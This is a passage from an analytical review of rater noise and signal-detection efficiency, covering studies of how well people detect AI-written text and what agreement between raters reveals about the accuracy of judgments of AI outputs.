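The best possible predictor is therefore right between x and (1 + √(2x − 1)) ÷ 2 of the time, where x is the agreement rate. Neri used the same limits. For the Dutch word task, agreement was 83%, so the best possible predictor would be right between 83% and 91% of the time. A real predictor can score below 83%.

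If a rater makes the same choice both times on 68% of repeated items, they could have an 80% chance of making their usual choice on every item, or they could be certain about 36% of the items and choose at random on the other 64%. The highest accuracy with which anyone could predict their choices is 80% in the first case and 68% in the second. Showing the items a third time wouldn't distinguish the cases, because in both the rater would make the same choice all three times on 52% of items. A fourth showing would distinguish them only narrowly, with the same choice all four times on 41% of items in the first case and 44% in the second. Asking how strongly the rater feels about each choice is an easier way to learn which items are uncertain.

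### Repeat judgments of AI outputs

The 68% figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026), a study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them. Participants supplied their own past ChatGPT queries and personal details, then compared pairs of answers by the same model, one written with access to those memories and one without. Ten of them came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons, with their earlier choices hidden.

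| First preference | Same answer preferred again | Agreement | Limits on the best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 59% | 59–71% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 74% | 74–85% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% | 68–80% |

If preference strength is normally distributed across pairs and centered on indifference, 68% agreement implies an a of about 0.93 and a ceiling of about 76%. By that estimate, the participants were about as noisy as people usually are in simple perceptual tasks.

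Strong preferences were more stable than slight ones. *Noise in Cognition* (2025), a review, describes a similar pattern in perception, where people get steadily better at telling two stimuli apart as the difference grows. But with so few comparisons, a gap of 15 points could easily be chance. The overall figure could plausibly be from 57% to 77%, and the range is wider still if the ten participants differed in consistency. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change, so a forced choice might have produced higher agreement. On the other hand, some may have remembered what they chose three days earlier, which could have inflated agreement.

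In the study, a model trained to predict which answer a participant would prefer was right 72.8% of the time on strong preferences from people it had not seen in training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes this as approaching the participants' own consistency of 73.9%, but that figure is only the lowest possible value for the highest accuracy any predictor could reach. If strong preferences are all about equally firm, a perfect predictor would reach 85%, 12 points above the model's score. A model without access to the individual's earlier choices may be unable to close all of that gap.

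The model was itself a regression on cues. In a fit to 291 strong preferences, the largest weights were for headings (+0.65) and relative length (+0.57), ahead of how relevant the memories were to the query (+0.39). One standard deviation more headings roughly doubled the odds that participants preferred an answer. Longer answers usually have more headings, so we can't conclude much from which of the first two weights is larger. The weights are also averages over many people, some of whom may have disliked headings. We can't call the weights wrong either, because the study had no target to compare people's choices with.

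Judgments that call for less taste may be steadier. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, and later showed them some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. The raters gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 of 24 for form and 19 of 24 for meaning, and never moved by more than one point. Repeating a rating on a five-point scale is harder than repeating a choice between two options, so these raters look more consistent than those in the memory study. Different raters differed by more than one point on the same pair in about a fifth of comparisons, which suggests that much of their disagreement was stable rather than noise.

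### Which remedy for which loss

Averaging removes noise. If a rater reads each essay n times, gives a confidence rating each time and forgets the earlier ones, the average rating has a² divided by n. Training or better instructions change the weights. For the two invented raters, assuming that training leaves a unchanged, efficiency becomes:

| Remedy | Wavering rater | Narrow rater |
|---|---|---|
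| None | 40% | 40% |
| Average of four readings | 64% | 47% |
| Training to ideal weights | 50% | 80% |
| Both | 80% | 94% |

The assumption about training has some support. Gold, Sekuler and Bennett (2004), in *Characterizing perceptual learning with external noise*, had people practise identifying unfamiliar visual patterns. By the end, some needed only a fourteenth of the original signal strength, yet their internal noise had barely changed. Practice had improved how they used the evidence. The same may not hold for prose, but a lesson about telltale phrases seems unlikely to make a rater less erratic.

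Changing the task can also reduce noise. When Kuuramo and colleagues made people remember a pattern for 4 seconds instead of half a second before comparing it with another, performance dropped by about 15%. Internal noise rose by 77%, while the weights people gave the pattern's features stayed practically the same. In an earlier study of visual memory, by contrast, noise stayed steady and people used the evidence less well. A rater who has to remember one long answer while reading another may have a similar difficulty, and showing the two side by side with the differences marked might help more than training.

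Fitting a regression to a rater's judgments can average away their noise without requiring more readings. The regression keeps the rater's weights but removes their inconsistency, so its efficiency is about r², provided that the list of cues is complete and the weights are well estimated. Replacing the wavering rater with this equation would raise efficiency from 40% to about 80%, while the narrow rater's equation would reach only 50%. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled lens model studies from many fields and found that equations fitted to judges outperformed the judges themselves, most clearly where there was an objective answer to check against.

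## How much evidence people use when detecting AI-written text

In most published experiments, people who try to tell AI-written text from human-written text score close to 50%. Calculating their efficiency also requires a measure of how much the texts differed, which only a few studies provide. Most of those studies suggest very low efficiency. None of them reports an efficiency, so the efficiencies below are calculated from published figures, as are the d' values, except those that Zhao and colleagues published. All the efficiencies and d' values rest on the usual assumption of normal distributions with equal width.

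### Early results

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) paid 780 people on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether a human or a machine wrote each of five passages. The passages were stories, local news articles and recipes, cut off after about 100 words. People classified 57.9% correctly when the machine-written passages came from GPT-2, which gives a d' of 0.40. With GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, they classified 49.9% correctly, for a d' of zero.

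People also had to explain their answers. They commented on form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as on content, and different people sometimes cited the same feature as evidence for opposite answers. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author, while others took them as a sign of a machine, including one who wrote that AI usually has "terrible grammer".

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training. Only practice on three examples with explanations raised accuracy significantly, to 55%. The gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

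We can't calculate an efficiency from these results because Clark and colleagues did not measure how much GPT-3's passages differed from the human ones. The evaluators' contradictory explanations don't show that they missed useful evidence, since people would also contradict each other if the passages contained none.

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions were written by AI. The texts were of the kind found in dating profiles, Airbnb host profiles and job applications. In the three main experiments, accuracy was between 50% and 52%. It didn't improve when people were paid for correct answers (51.6%) or told after each text whether they had been right (51.2%).

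A separate group of 1,300 crowdworkers read the same texts and marked those that seemed nonsensical or repetitive, or had grammatical problems. Jakesch and colleagues turned these marks into a simple rule, which classified a text as AI-written if at least one of its two or three labellers had found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, against 51.7% for the people who had judged authorship directly. Those accuracies correspond to d' values of 0.44 and 0.09, so

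efficiency = (0.09 ÷ 0.44)² ≈ 4%

The ideal observer must do at least as well as the rule, so people's true efficiency was probably lower than this. However, the comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because each judged alone while the rule combined the marks of two or three labellers. Based on the published rates, one labeller's marks would have given the right answer about 55% of the time, which would raise the upper limit on participants' efficiency to about 12%.

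Jakesch and colleagues ran two regressions on the features of the texts, one to predict participants' answers and one to predict the true source, and found that participants gave too little weight to nonsense and repetition. Participants could evidently have noticed these cues, because the labellers did.

| Feature of the text | Change in the odds that people answered "AI" | Change in the odds that it was AI |
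|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | +10.5% | +23% |
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |

People treated grammatical problems, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, when these were signs of a human author. They also treated first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although neither was significantly associated with human or AI authorship.

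Because people share these mistakes, their judgments are predictable. Jakesch and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which texts people would judge to be human-written, then used them to select AI-written texts for three further experiments. People judged the selected texts to be human-written 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for texts written by people, which gives a d' of about −0.36. The selected texts still contained evidence of their origin, but people weighted the cues in the wrong direction.

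### Evidence present and evidence extracted

The labellers' rule was a very weak reference observer. Zhao and colleagues' classifiers were much stronger, and were right 98.3% of the time for GPT-4's answers and 92.5% for GPT-5's. Zhao and colleagues distinguish a failure of encoding, when the text contains little evidence of who wrote it, from a failure of readout, when the judge doesn't extract evidence that is there.

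Zhao and colleagues kept only answers that explained the story correctly, so that judges couldn't identify the AI by its misunderstandings. This left 119 pairs of human and GPT-4 answers and 120 pairs of human and GPT-5 answers. Each of the 3,824 participants judged one pair and was asked either which answer was human or which was AI. Eight people answered each question about each pair, four with the human answer first and four with it second. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also each judged pairs that included their own answers.

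The classifiers were logistic regressions on 12 features, including length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy. To compare them with the human judges, we need to convert their accuracy to the same d' scale. Zhao and colleagues calculated d' as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), without the usual division by √2 for pairs, so the equivalent for the classifiers is 2 × z(accuracy). This gives them a d' of 4.24 for GPT-4's answers and 2.88 for GPT-5's.

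The published d' for people judging GPT-4's answers was 1.36 when they looked for the AI answer and 1.10 when they looked for the human one, which gives efficiencies of about 10% and 7%. For GPT-5's answers, their efficiencies were about 7% and 1%. GPT-5 as a judge had d' values of 2.09 and 2.01, for an efficiency of about 50%.

These figures are only indicative because Zhao and colleagues calculated d' separately for each pair of texts, from about eight judgments, and used the log-linear correction for perfect scores. With this method, a pair that every judge gets right has a d' of only 2.6, so a judge who never made a mistake would appear to have an efficiency of 79% on GPT-5's answers and 37% on GPT-4's.

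Accuracies over all the pairs would avoid this problem. Zhao and colleagues don't report them, but we can estimate them from the published averages. With four judgments in each order, each pair can contribute only a few possible values, so only a narrow range of accuracies could produce those averages.

| Judge and question | Published d' | Efficiency from that d' | Accuracy it implies | Efficiency from that accuracy |
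|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: which is GPT-4's? | 1.36 | 10% | 75–80% | 10–16% |
| People: which is human, not GPT-4's? | 1.10 | 7% | 70–76% | 6–11% |
| People: which is GPT-5's? | 0.77 | 7% | 63–69% | 5–12% |
| People: which is human, not GPT-5's? | 0.27 | 1% | 52–59% | 0.2–2% |
| GPT-5: which is GPT-5's? | 2.09 | 53% | 90–92% | 81–97% |
| GPT-5: which is human? | 2.01 | 49% | 89–91% | 70–86% |

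The last column is more trustworthy. It hardly changes the efficiency for people, but it raises GPT-5's well above 50%, because GPT-5 was nearly as accurate as the classifier.

Even the last column depends on how good the classifiers were. They used only 12 features, and if they missed other evidence, every efficiency in the table is too high. With only 120 pairs, the classifier's accuracy on GPT-5's answers also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 87.5% to 97.5%. That range alone means people's efficiency, estimated at 7%, could be anywhere from 4% to 11%.

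People did worse with GPT-5's answers than with GPT-4's because the answers contained less evidence and people used a smaller share of it. The square of the classifier's d', which measures the amount of evidence, fell by about half. The square of people's d' fell by about two thirds when they looked for the AI answer and by 94% when they looked for the human one.

### Which cues people used

The cue weights suggest why. GPT-4's answers were much longer than the human ones, and people correctly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were about as long as the human ones and differed mainly in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. People made little use of either difference and continued to rely on length.

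Zhao and colleagues measured how well a judge's weights matched the classifier's on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the same relative weights and −1 means opposite weights. People scored 0.78 and 0.70 on the two questions about GPT-4's answers, but 0.62 and 0.35 for GPT-5's. GPT-5 as a judge scored 0.92 on both.

If the cues were uncorrelated, this number would equal r, the measure of how good a judge's weights are. For the question "which is GPT-4's?", r² would be 61%, but people's efficiency was 10% to 16%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from inconsistency, with an *a* of about 2, the top of the usual range. Because a different person made each judgment, this inconsistency includes lasting differences between people as well as each person's own wavering. For the question "which is human?" with GPT-5's answers, the weights alone would reduce efficiency to about 12%, so they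 accounted for a much larger share of the loss.

Some people had changed how much weight they gave to different cues. Participants who used chatbots at least a few times a week paid attention to punctuation and typing errors, and they were better at picking out GPT-5's answers than less frequent users. Chatbot use made no clear difference to how well people found the human answer or performed with GPT-4's answers.

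Every judge also had to explain how they had decided. For GPT-4's answers, people's explanations matched the weights behind their choices fairly well, at 0.64 and 0.62 on the same scale. But when people were looking for GPT-5's answers, the features they mentioned overlapped with the ones that predicted their choices no more than expected by chance. GPT-5's own explanations matched its choices at only 0.30. They described greater detail and readability as signs of AI, but GPT-5 tended to attribute more detailed and readable answers to humans. Experimenters should therefore estimate a judge's cue weights from the judge's choices.

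### Readers who use language models for writing

The participants in these experiments were mostly ordinary internet users. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for people who could do better. They started with five freelancers, who each read 60 magazine and newspaper articles of up to 1,000 words. People had written half, and GPT-4o had written the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The readers had to write a paragraph explaining each answer, and nobody told them whether they were right.

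Four of the first five readers rarely used language models, or never for writing. They labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, which gives a d' of about 0.13. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, who all did well on the same articles. On average, the five experienced readers caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% or 4% of the human ones, for a d' of about 3.2.

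The squared ratio of the two d' values implies that the inexperienced readers used about 0.2% as much of the evidence as the experienced readers did, though with so few judgments the true figure could be as high as 2%. The inexperienced readers seemed unaware that they were missing anything, since their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

The inexperienced readers' explanations contain some of the mistakes that Jakesch and colleagues had found. These readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI and thought that people make fewer grammatical errors than models do. The experienced readers knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", and also looked for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions.

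The experienced readers then judged another 240 articles, including some by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some that a model had paraphrased to evade detection. The last two sets used OpenAI's o1-pro, a reasoning model released during the study, and for the final set it was also instructed to make its writing seem more human. A majority vote of the five readers was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

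Individual results varied more. Annotator 3 caught 93% of the AI articles in the first three sets, with hardly any false alarms, but then caught only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 in the final set, apparently because informal writing looked human. Annotator 2 had never used Claude and relied heavily on words that OpenAI's models use often. This reader's d' fell from about 3.8 to 1.3 on Claude's articles.

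We can't calculate the experienced readers' efficiency exactly because the best reference observer, Pangram, classified all 60 of the first articles correctly. A perfect score on 30 texts of each kind is compatible with true error rates of nearly 10%, and so with a d' as low as 2.6, which is below the readers' own. Pangram's d' could also be far above theirs.

The two d' values for the later Pangram 4 conflict. The experienced readers' efficiency would be 24% if d' is 6.6 and 89% if it is 3.4, while the inexperienced readers' would be about 0.04% or 0.14%. We can therefore be confident that the inexperienced readers missed nearly all the evidence, even without knowing exactly how much there was. Desai and colleagues found that current detectors and leading language models are nearly perfect on undisguised AI prose, so the difficulty of knowing how much evidence there was will be common.

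### Reports of chance performance in 2026

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to identify AI-generated text, images or voices. Researchers in 17 of the studies expressed doubt that people could do better than chance. Of 24 results on text, only two had a confidence interval entirely above 50%.

But those intervals are too wide, because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size and ignored how many texts each one judged. For example, two raters in a study by M. A. Goodman and colleagues read personal statements for a physical therapy course and identified the AI-written ones with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the interval runs from about 33% to 100%, so the result doesn't count as better than chance. The review gives a fair idea of typical accuracy but obscures exceptional results like this one.

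Some reports of chance performance also look different when we calculate d'. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models rewrite six posts from before 2020, with instructions such as "Refine this post." Each of 214 people judged one original and three rewritten posts. They were right 49.1% of the time, which Joos and colleagues describe as near chance.

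That figure counts "don't know" as a wrong answer. When people gave a definite answer, they called 276 of 551 rewritten posts and 48 of 192 original posts AI. The hit rate is 50% and the false-alarm rate is 25%, so d' is about 0.68. Treating the "don't know" answers as coin tosses would lower it only to about 0.6. People could tell the posts apart to some extent, but they required a lot of evidence before answering "AI", and three quarters of the posts were AI rewrites. With the same d', a neutral criterion and equal numbers of each kind of post, they would be right about 63% of the time.

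We can't convert this into an efficiency because Joos and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the posts. The rewriting was also often fairly light, so the ideal observer's d' may have been much lower than for text that a model wrote from scratch.

The opposite problem affects two studies by the same team that used the same website, where visitors judge fragments of news. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people rated AI-written and human-written fragments about equally likely to be human. But about 98% of the fragments were AI-written. If the 2,318 judgments were divided in the same proportion, only about 46 were about human-written fragments, and the true d' could be 0.3 higher or lower than the estimate.

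The second study, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), reports that people correctly identified 58.4% of the AI texts. It doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so we can't calculate d'. People who took more than 34 seconds were right about the source 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for those who were faster. Careful reading may explain the difference, but nearly all the texts were AI-written, so being more inclined to answer "machine" would also have raised a person's score.

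Other studies are too small to establish that people can't do the task. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers correctly identified the source of 34 of 60 translated excerpts, a d' of 0.34, but the true value could plausibly lie between −0.3 and 1.0. After seeing both translations of a passage, readers judged the one they preferred to be the human one in 28 of 30 cases. Anyone who uses quality as a cue in this way will do worse as machine translation improves, even if other differences remain.

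### Two studies in which people did well

Physicists did better at identifying AI-written research proposals. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, collected eight one-page proposals by researchers and 24 by mid-2025 language models for the same projects. They had ChatGPT correct the researchers' grammar to remove obvious clues. Four senior scientists correctly identified 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones, which gives a d' of about 1.4. Their individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

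Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 classified all 32 proposals correctly. With only eight human proposals, we can learn little about the true d' from a perfect score, so we can only say that the scientists' efficiency was probably below about 70%. The scientists' comments suggest that inconsistency was part of the problem. The same feature of the same proposal could strike one reviewer as human and another as AI, and one reviewer guessed "AI" after having "already selected two humans". The models described many of the same cues as the scientists, including specific citations and round-number timelines.

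In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one student read 120 introductions to research articles, each about 600 words long and half of them written by Claude. Before starting, the student read a guide to the rhetorical steps in such introductions and a short summary of how human and AI texts differed in using them. The student classified 108 correctly, mistaking six AI texts for human and six human texts for AI, which gives a d' of 2.6.

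Highlighting the rhetorical steps in half of the introductions made no difference to the student's accuracy, which was 54 of 60 both with and without highlights. The student reported working out the steps mentally when they were not highlighted, so knowing which pattern to look for seems to have been enough. Claude's introductions were more uniform when it had received the same guide to rhetorical steps before writing. The student identified all 30 of these as AI-written, compared with 24 of the 30 that Claude wrote without the guide.

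### Did people notice something that measured features missed?

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) suggests that human judges can pick up differences that features don't capture. If so, feature-based classifiers such as those of Zhao and colleagues would miss evidence, and people's efficiency would be even lower than calculated.

In Tabach's experiment, 21 people wrote opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available. The website warned some of them that an AI detector would check their work. Then 251 judges saw pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and had to say which was "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.15. The two groups' pieces looked similar on measures such as vocabulary, sentence length and pronoun use.

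But Tabach compared the features only by looking at their distributions, without a statistical test or a classifier. Two groups that differ by a d' of 0.15 have distributions that overlap by 94%, so they would look alike on a graph even if a feature accounted for the judges' entire preference. Detecting a difference that small would take about 700 texts in each group, and Tabach had 41 in total.

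The judges' preference may not be a general effect of the warning either. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose their two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the preference for warned writers falls to 52.1%, which cuts the square of d' to about a quarter of its original value. The reported p-value of 0.0002 also assumes that all 1,999 choices are independent, though they involve only 41 texts by 21 people. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think the judges noticed something unmeasurable.

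### Why the results differ so much

The following table compares the main results using d' for single texts. The values for the pairs used by Zhao and colleagues come from the accuracies calculated above.

| Readers | Texts | d' |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (Clark and colleagues) | 100-word passages, GPT-2 | 0.40 |
| Crowdworkers (Clark and colleagues) | 100-word passages, GPT-3 | 0 |
| Online participants (Jakesch and colleagues) | Self-descriptions | 0.09 |
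| Online participants, looking for the AI answer (Zhao and colleagues) | Answers about stories, GPT-4 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Online participants, looking for the AI answer (Zhao and colleagues) | Answers about stories, GPT-5 | 0.5–0.7 |
| LinkedIn users (Joos and colleagues) | Posts that AI rewrote | 0.7 |
| Scientists (Liu and colleagues) | One-page proposals | 1.4 |
| Inexperienced readers (Russell and colleagues) | Articles, GPT-4o | 0.13 |
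| Frequent users of AI for writing (Russell and colleagues) | Articles, GPT-4o | 3.2 |
| One briefed student (*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?*) | Article introductions, Claude | 2.6 |

The evidence is strongest for experience. Russell and colleagues gave both groups the same articles and instructions, so text length, genre and model can't explain the difference between them. They tested only nine people and looked for frequent users because the first one had done so well, but luck is unlikely to explain the success of the four they recruited afterwards. Frequent users may also have been better readers to begin with, since some worked as editors or copywriters.

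Detection seems to depend on knowing which cues distinguish AI-written from human-written text, rather than on practice in judging. Immediate feedback did not help the participants of Jakesch and colleagues, who lacked the accurate description of such cues that the briefed student had. Frequent users may acquire similar knowledge by reading a lot of text that they know came from a model.

General familiarity with misinformation may not help people detect AI-written text. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people who said they were familiar with fake news judged the source of a text more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. *Interrupting the Chain* found that such people were more suspicious but hardly more accurate, with correlations below 0.12. When nearly every text is AI-written, suspicious people can easily score well without being better at telling AI text from human text.

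Longer texts contain more evidence, so the 100-word passages in Clark and colleagues' study limited how well any reader could do. But inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study performed close to chance even with articles of up to 1,000 words. Extra length probably helps little when readers don't know what to look for. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving the same readers long and short versions of a text.

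Genre affects which cues are available. A scientist's proposal may cite particular papers or give a measured value that only a specialist would choose, while a dating profile offers few such details. But the people who judged the proposals were also experts in the broader field, so the study by Liu and colleagues can't separate the effect of genre from the effect of the readers' expertise. The LinkedIn posts are also hard to compare with other genres, because the edited posts kept much of their human authors' content.

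People's accuracy at detecting AI text fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but newer or larger models aren't always harder to detect. Joos and colleagues found that people recognised 49% of the posts rewritten by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large commercial model, and only 37% of those by Gemma 3, a small open one. People recognised more of the posts when the models were asked not to sound like AI than when they were simply asked to refine the text.

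Readers' performance seems to depend on whether their cue weights suit the particular model. Length was a useful cue for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5, and a list of words that OpenAI's models use often worked poorly for Claude. Four of the five experienced readers coped with o1-pro straight away, but the fifth failed almost completely, with no earlier drop in performance. An organisation that relies on experienced readers would therefore have to retest each of them when a new model appears, just as it would retest a detector.

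## What agreement between raters reveals, and what pooling them gains

Many studies of raters have no ground truth, so they report how often the raters agree with each other. High agreement doesn't imply high efficiency. Raters who all call formal essays "AI" and chatty ones "human" will agree on every essay, but their d' and efficiency will be zero if formality is unrelated to authorship.

### The usual measures

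Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same answer from two raters. Two people who toss coins agree on half of all two-choice items, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people working in pairs checked 90 chatbot answers for a named fault. The pairs agreed on 88.9% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.76, which implies chance agreement of about 54%. If each rater had found the fault in only 10% of the answers, chance agreement would have been 82%, and the same 88.9% would have given a kappa of 0.38. Kappa therefore depends on how common the fault is as well as on the raters.

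Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings and ordered scales, and falls below zero when raters agree less than chance would predict.

For numerical ratings, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between items. It rises when the items differ more in quality, even if the raters are no more careful. Some versions are also lower when some raters are stricter than others, which does not affect an ordinary correlation.

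All these measures compare raters with other raters. Efficiency compares them with the evidence.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose two raters answer two-choice questions, each with accuracy a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the formula has the same form as for one rater's repeated choices:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Two raters who agree 73% of the time would each be about 84% accurate. An accuracy of about 16% would produce the same agreement rate, because raters also agree when they are both wrong.

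This inference fails when raters share errors. Each row below describes two equally skilled raters who agree on 73% of items, assuming normal distributions, equally common classes and no bias toward either answer. The ideal observer has a d' of 3.

| Correlation of the raters' errors | Accuracy of each | d' of each | Efficiency of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 2.0 | 44% |
| 0.56 | 69% | 1.0 | 11% |
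| 0.66 | 50% | 0 | 0% |

The last row resembles the study by Jakesch and colleagues, whose online participants shared mistaken ideas about AI writing and scored close to 50%. Keeping raters apart doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (2023) points out that members of a group usually have partly correlated evidence even when they don't communicate.

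Low agreement between raters is more informative about their accuracy than high agreement. When two raters give opposite answers to a two-choice question, one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 27% of items, their average accuracy can't exceed 86.5%. This limit holds regardless of how their errors are correlated. High agreement doesn't guarantee that their accuracy is above chance.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how a shared error can pass the standard checks. Kishore simulated human and AI scores for 120 requests written by learners of English, and made the AI scores favour longer requests. The averaged AI scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human average and had nearly the same overall mean. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the gap between AI and human scores varied with request length. If the simulated people had favoured longer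 requests equally, that check would have missed the bias too.

A judge can also score consistently but agree poorly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small language models score the same 300 answers three times each. One model gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters.

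### How much raters agree about AI outputs

Agreement is low when people judge the merit of ideas. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked two researchers to rank four AI-generated research proposals on each of ten topics, by criteria such as novelty and feasibility. The two researchers' preferences matched exactly in 44.0% of comparisons. In another 46.0%, one called a tie and the other did not. They preferred opposite proposals in only 10%.

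Raters also agree only weakly about persuasiveness and business advice. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed 56.0% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive, with an alpha of 0.118. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI advice to managers, and the average rank correlation between two experts was 0.158.

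Agreement among clinicians varies with the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots, with a kappa of 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing the problem and 0.40 for endorsement. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), raters compared 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogues, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. The largest of these datasets is HealthBench, in which 186 physicians judged whether chatbot answers met specific medical criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 65% of cases by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36.

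At the other extreme, Tiwari's nine raters scored answers from a tiny version of GPT-2 on a 100-point scale, and their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. The ICC for the nine raters' average score was 0.996. The questions included arithmetic and simple facts, and such a weak model probably failed many of them outright, which would have made the scoring easy.

Close cases are harder to judge. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on borderline ones, though this pattern results partly from measuring quality by the same physicians' verdicts. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, timed 20 graduate-level researchers comparing answers. The researchers needed 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from six different models and 10.4 minutes when all came from one. Much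 of the variation in published agreement figures may therefore reflect how much the outputs differ.

Agreement between raters was also modest in early work on learning from human feedback. Feng and colleagues cite 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two projects from 2023 that compared chatbot answers. Borgohain and Mariathas cite more than 80% for MT-Bench, presumably because that figure leaves out ties. If every comparison had a right answer and raters' errors were independent, 66% agreement would mean that raters were right about 78% of the time.

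Researchers often measure how often an AI judge agrees with the human majority, then compare that rate with how often two people agree. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a model agreed with the majority 72.0% of the time, while individuals agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. This doesn't show that the model judged better than a person, because a majority's judgments are less noisy than an individual's. *What Users Cannot See* gives the same warning about its own results.

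### What pooling gains

Suppose m equally good raters each give a confidence rating, and we average the ratings. Scale each rater's ratings to a standard deviation of 1 within each class. Averaging leaves the distance between the classes at d' but reduces the spread. If the errors of any two raters correlate at c, then

variance of the average = (1 + (m − 1)c) ÷ m

The sum of the ratings contains m variances of 1 and m(m − 1) covariances of c, and averaging divides that total by m². Dividing the squared distance by this variance gives

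pooled d'² = d'² × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)c)

For raters with a d' of 1, the pooled d' is:

| Raters | c = 0 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

If raters are equally sensitive and their errors have a correlation of c = 0.3, averaging five of them gives 1.5 times the sensitivity of one rater, compared with 2.2 times if their errors were independent. Adding more raters can't raise the gain above 1.83 (1 ÷ √0.3), because averaging reduces the errors peculiar to each rater but not the errors they share.

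Efficiency grows by the same factor as d'². If one rater has an efficiency of 10% and c is 0.3, five pooled raters reach 23%, and even a very large panel stays below one third.

Some correlation between raters' errors is harmless, because a human essay that happens to read like a model's will mislead the ideal observer too. Each rater's evidence correlates with the ideal observer's at the square root of the rater's efficiency, so if two raters share nothing else, their errors correlate at the efficiency itself. If c were 0.1 for our 10% raters, a large enough panel would approach the ideal observer. At 0.3, the excess over 0.1 comes from mistakes the raters share, such as trusting the same worthless cue.

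Pooling raters helps more when they use different cues. Suppose one rater judges only by punctuation and another only by sentence length, the two cues are independent, and each carries half the evidence. If the ideal observer's d' is 2, each rater is right 76% of the time and they agree on only 64% of essays, but their averaged ratings match the ideal observer. Replacing one rater with a copy of the other would raise agreement to 100% but lower the panel's efficiency to 50%. Similarly, the majority vote of the five frequent users of AI in Russell and colleagues' study made only one error, because their individual mistakes rarely coincided.

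Studies usually report a different benefit of pooling, which is that the average becomes more repeatable. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of m ratings when two single ratings correlate at r:

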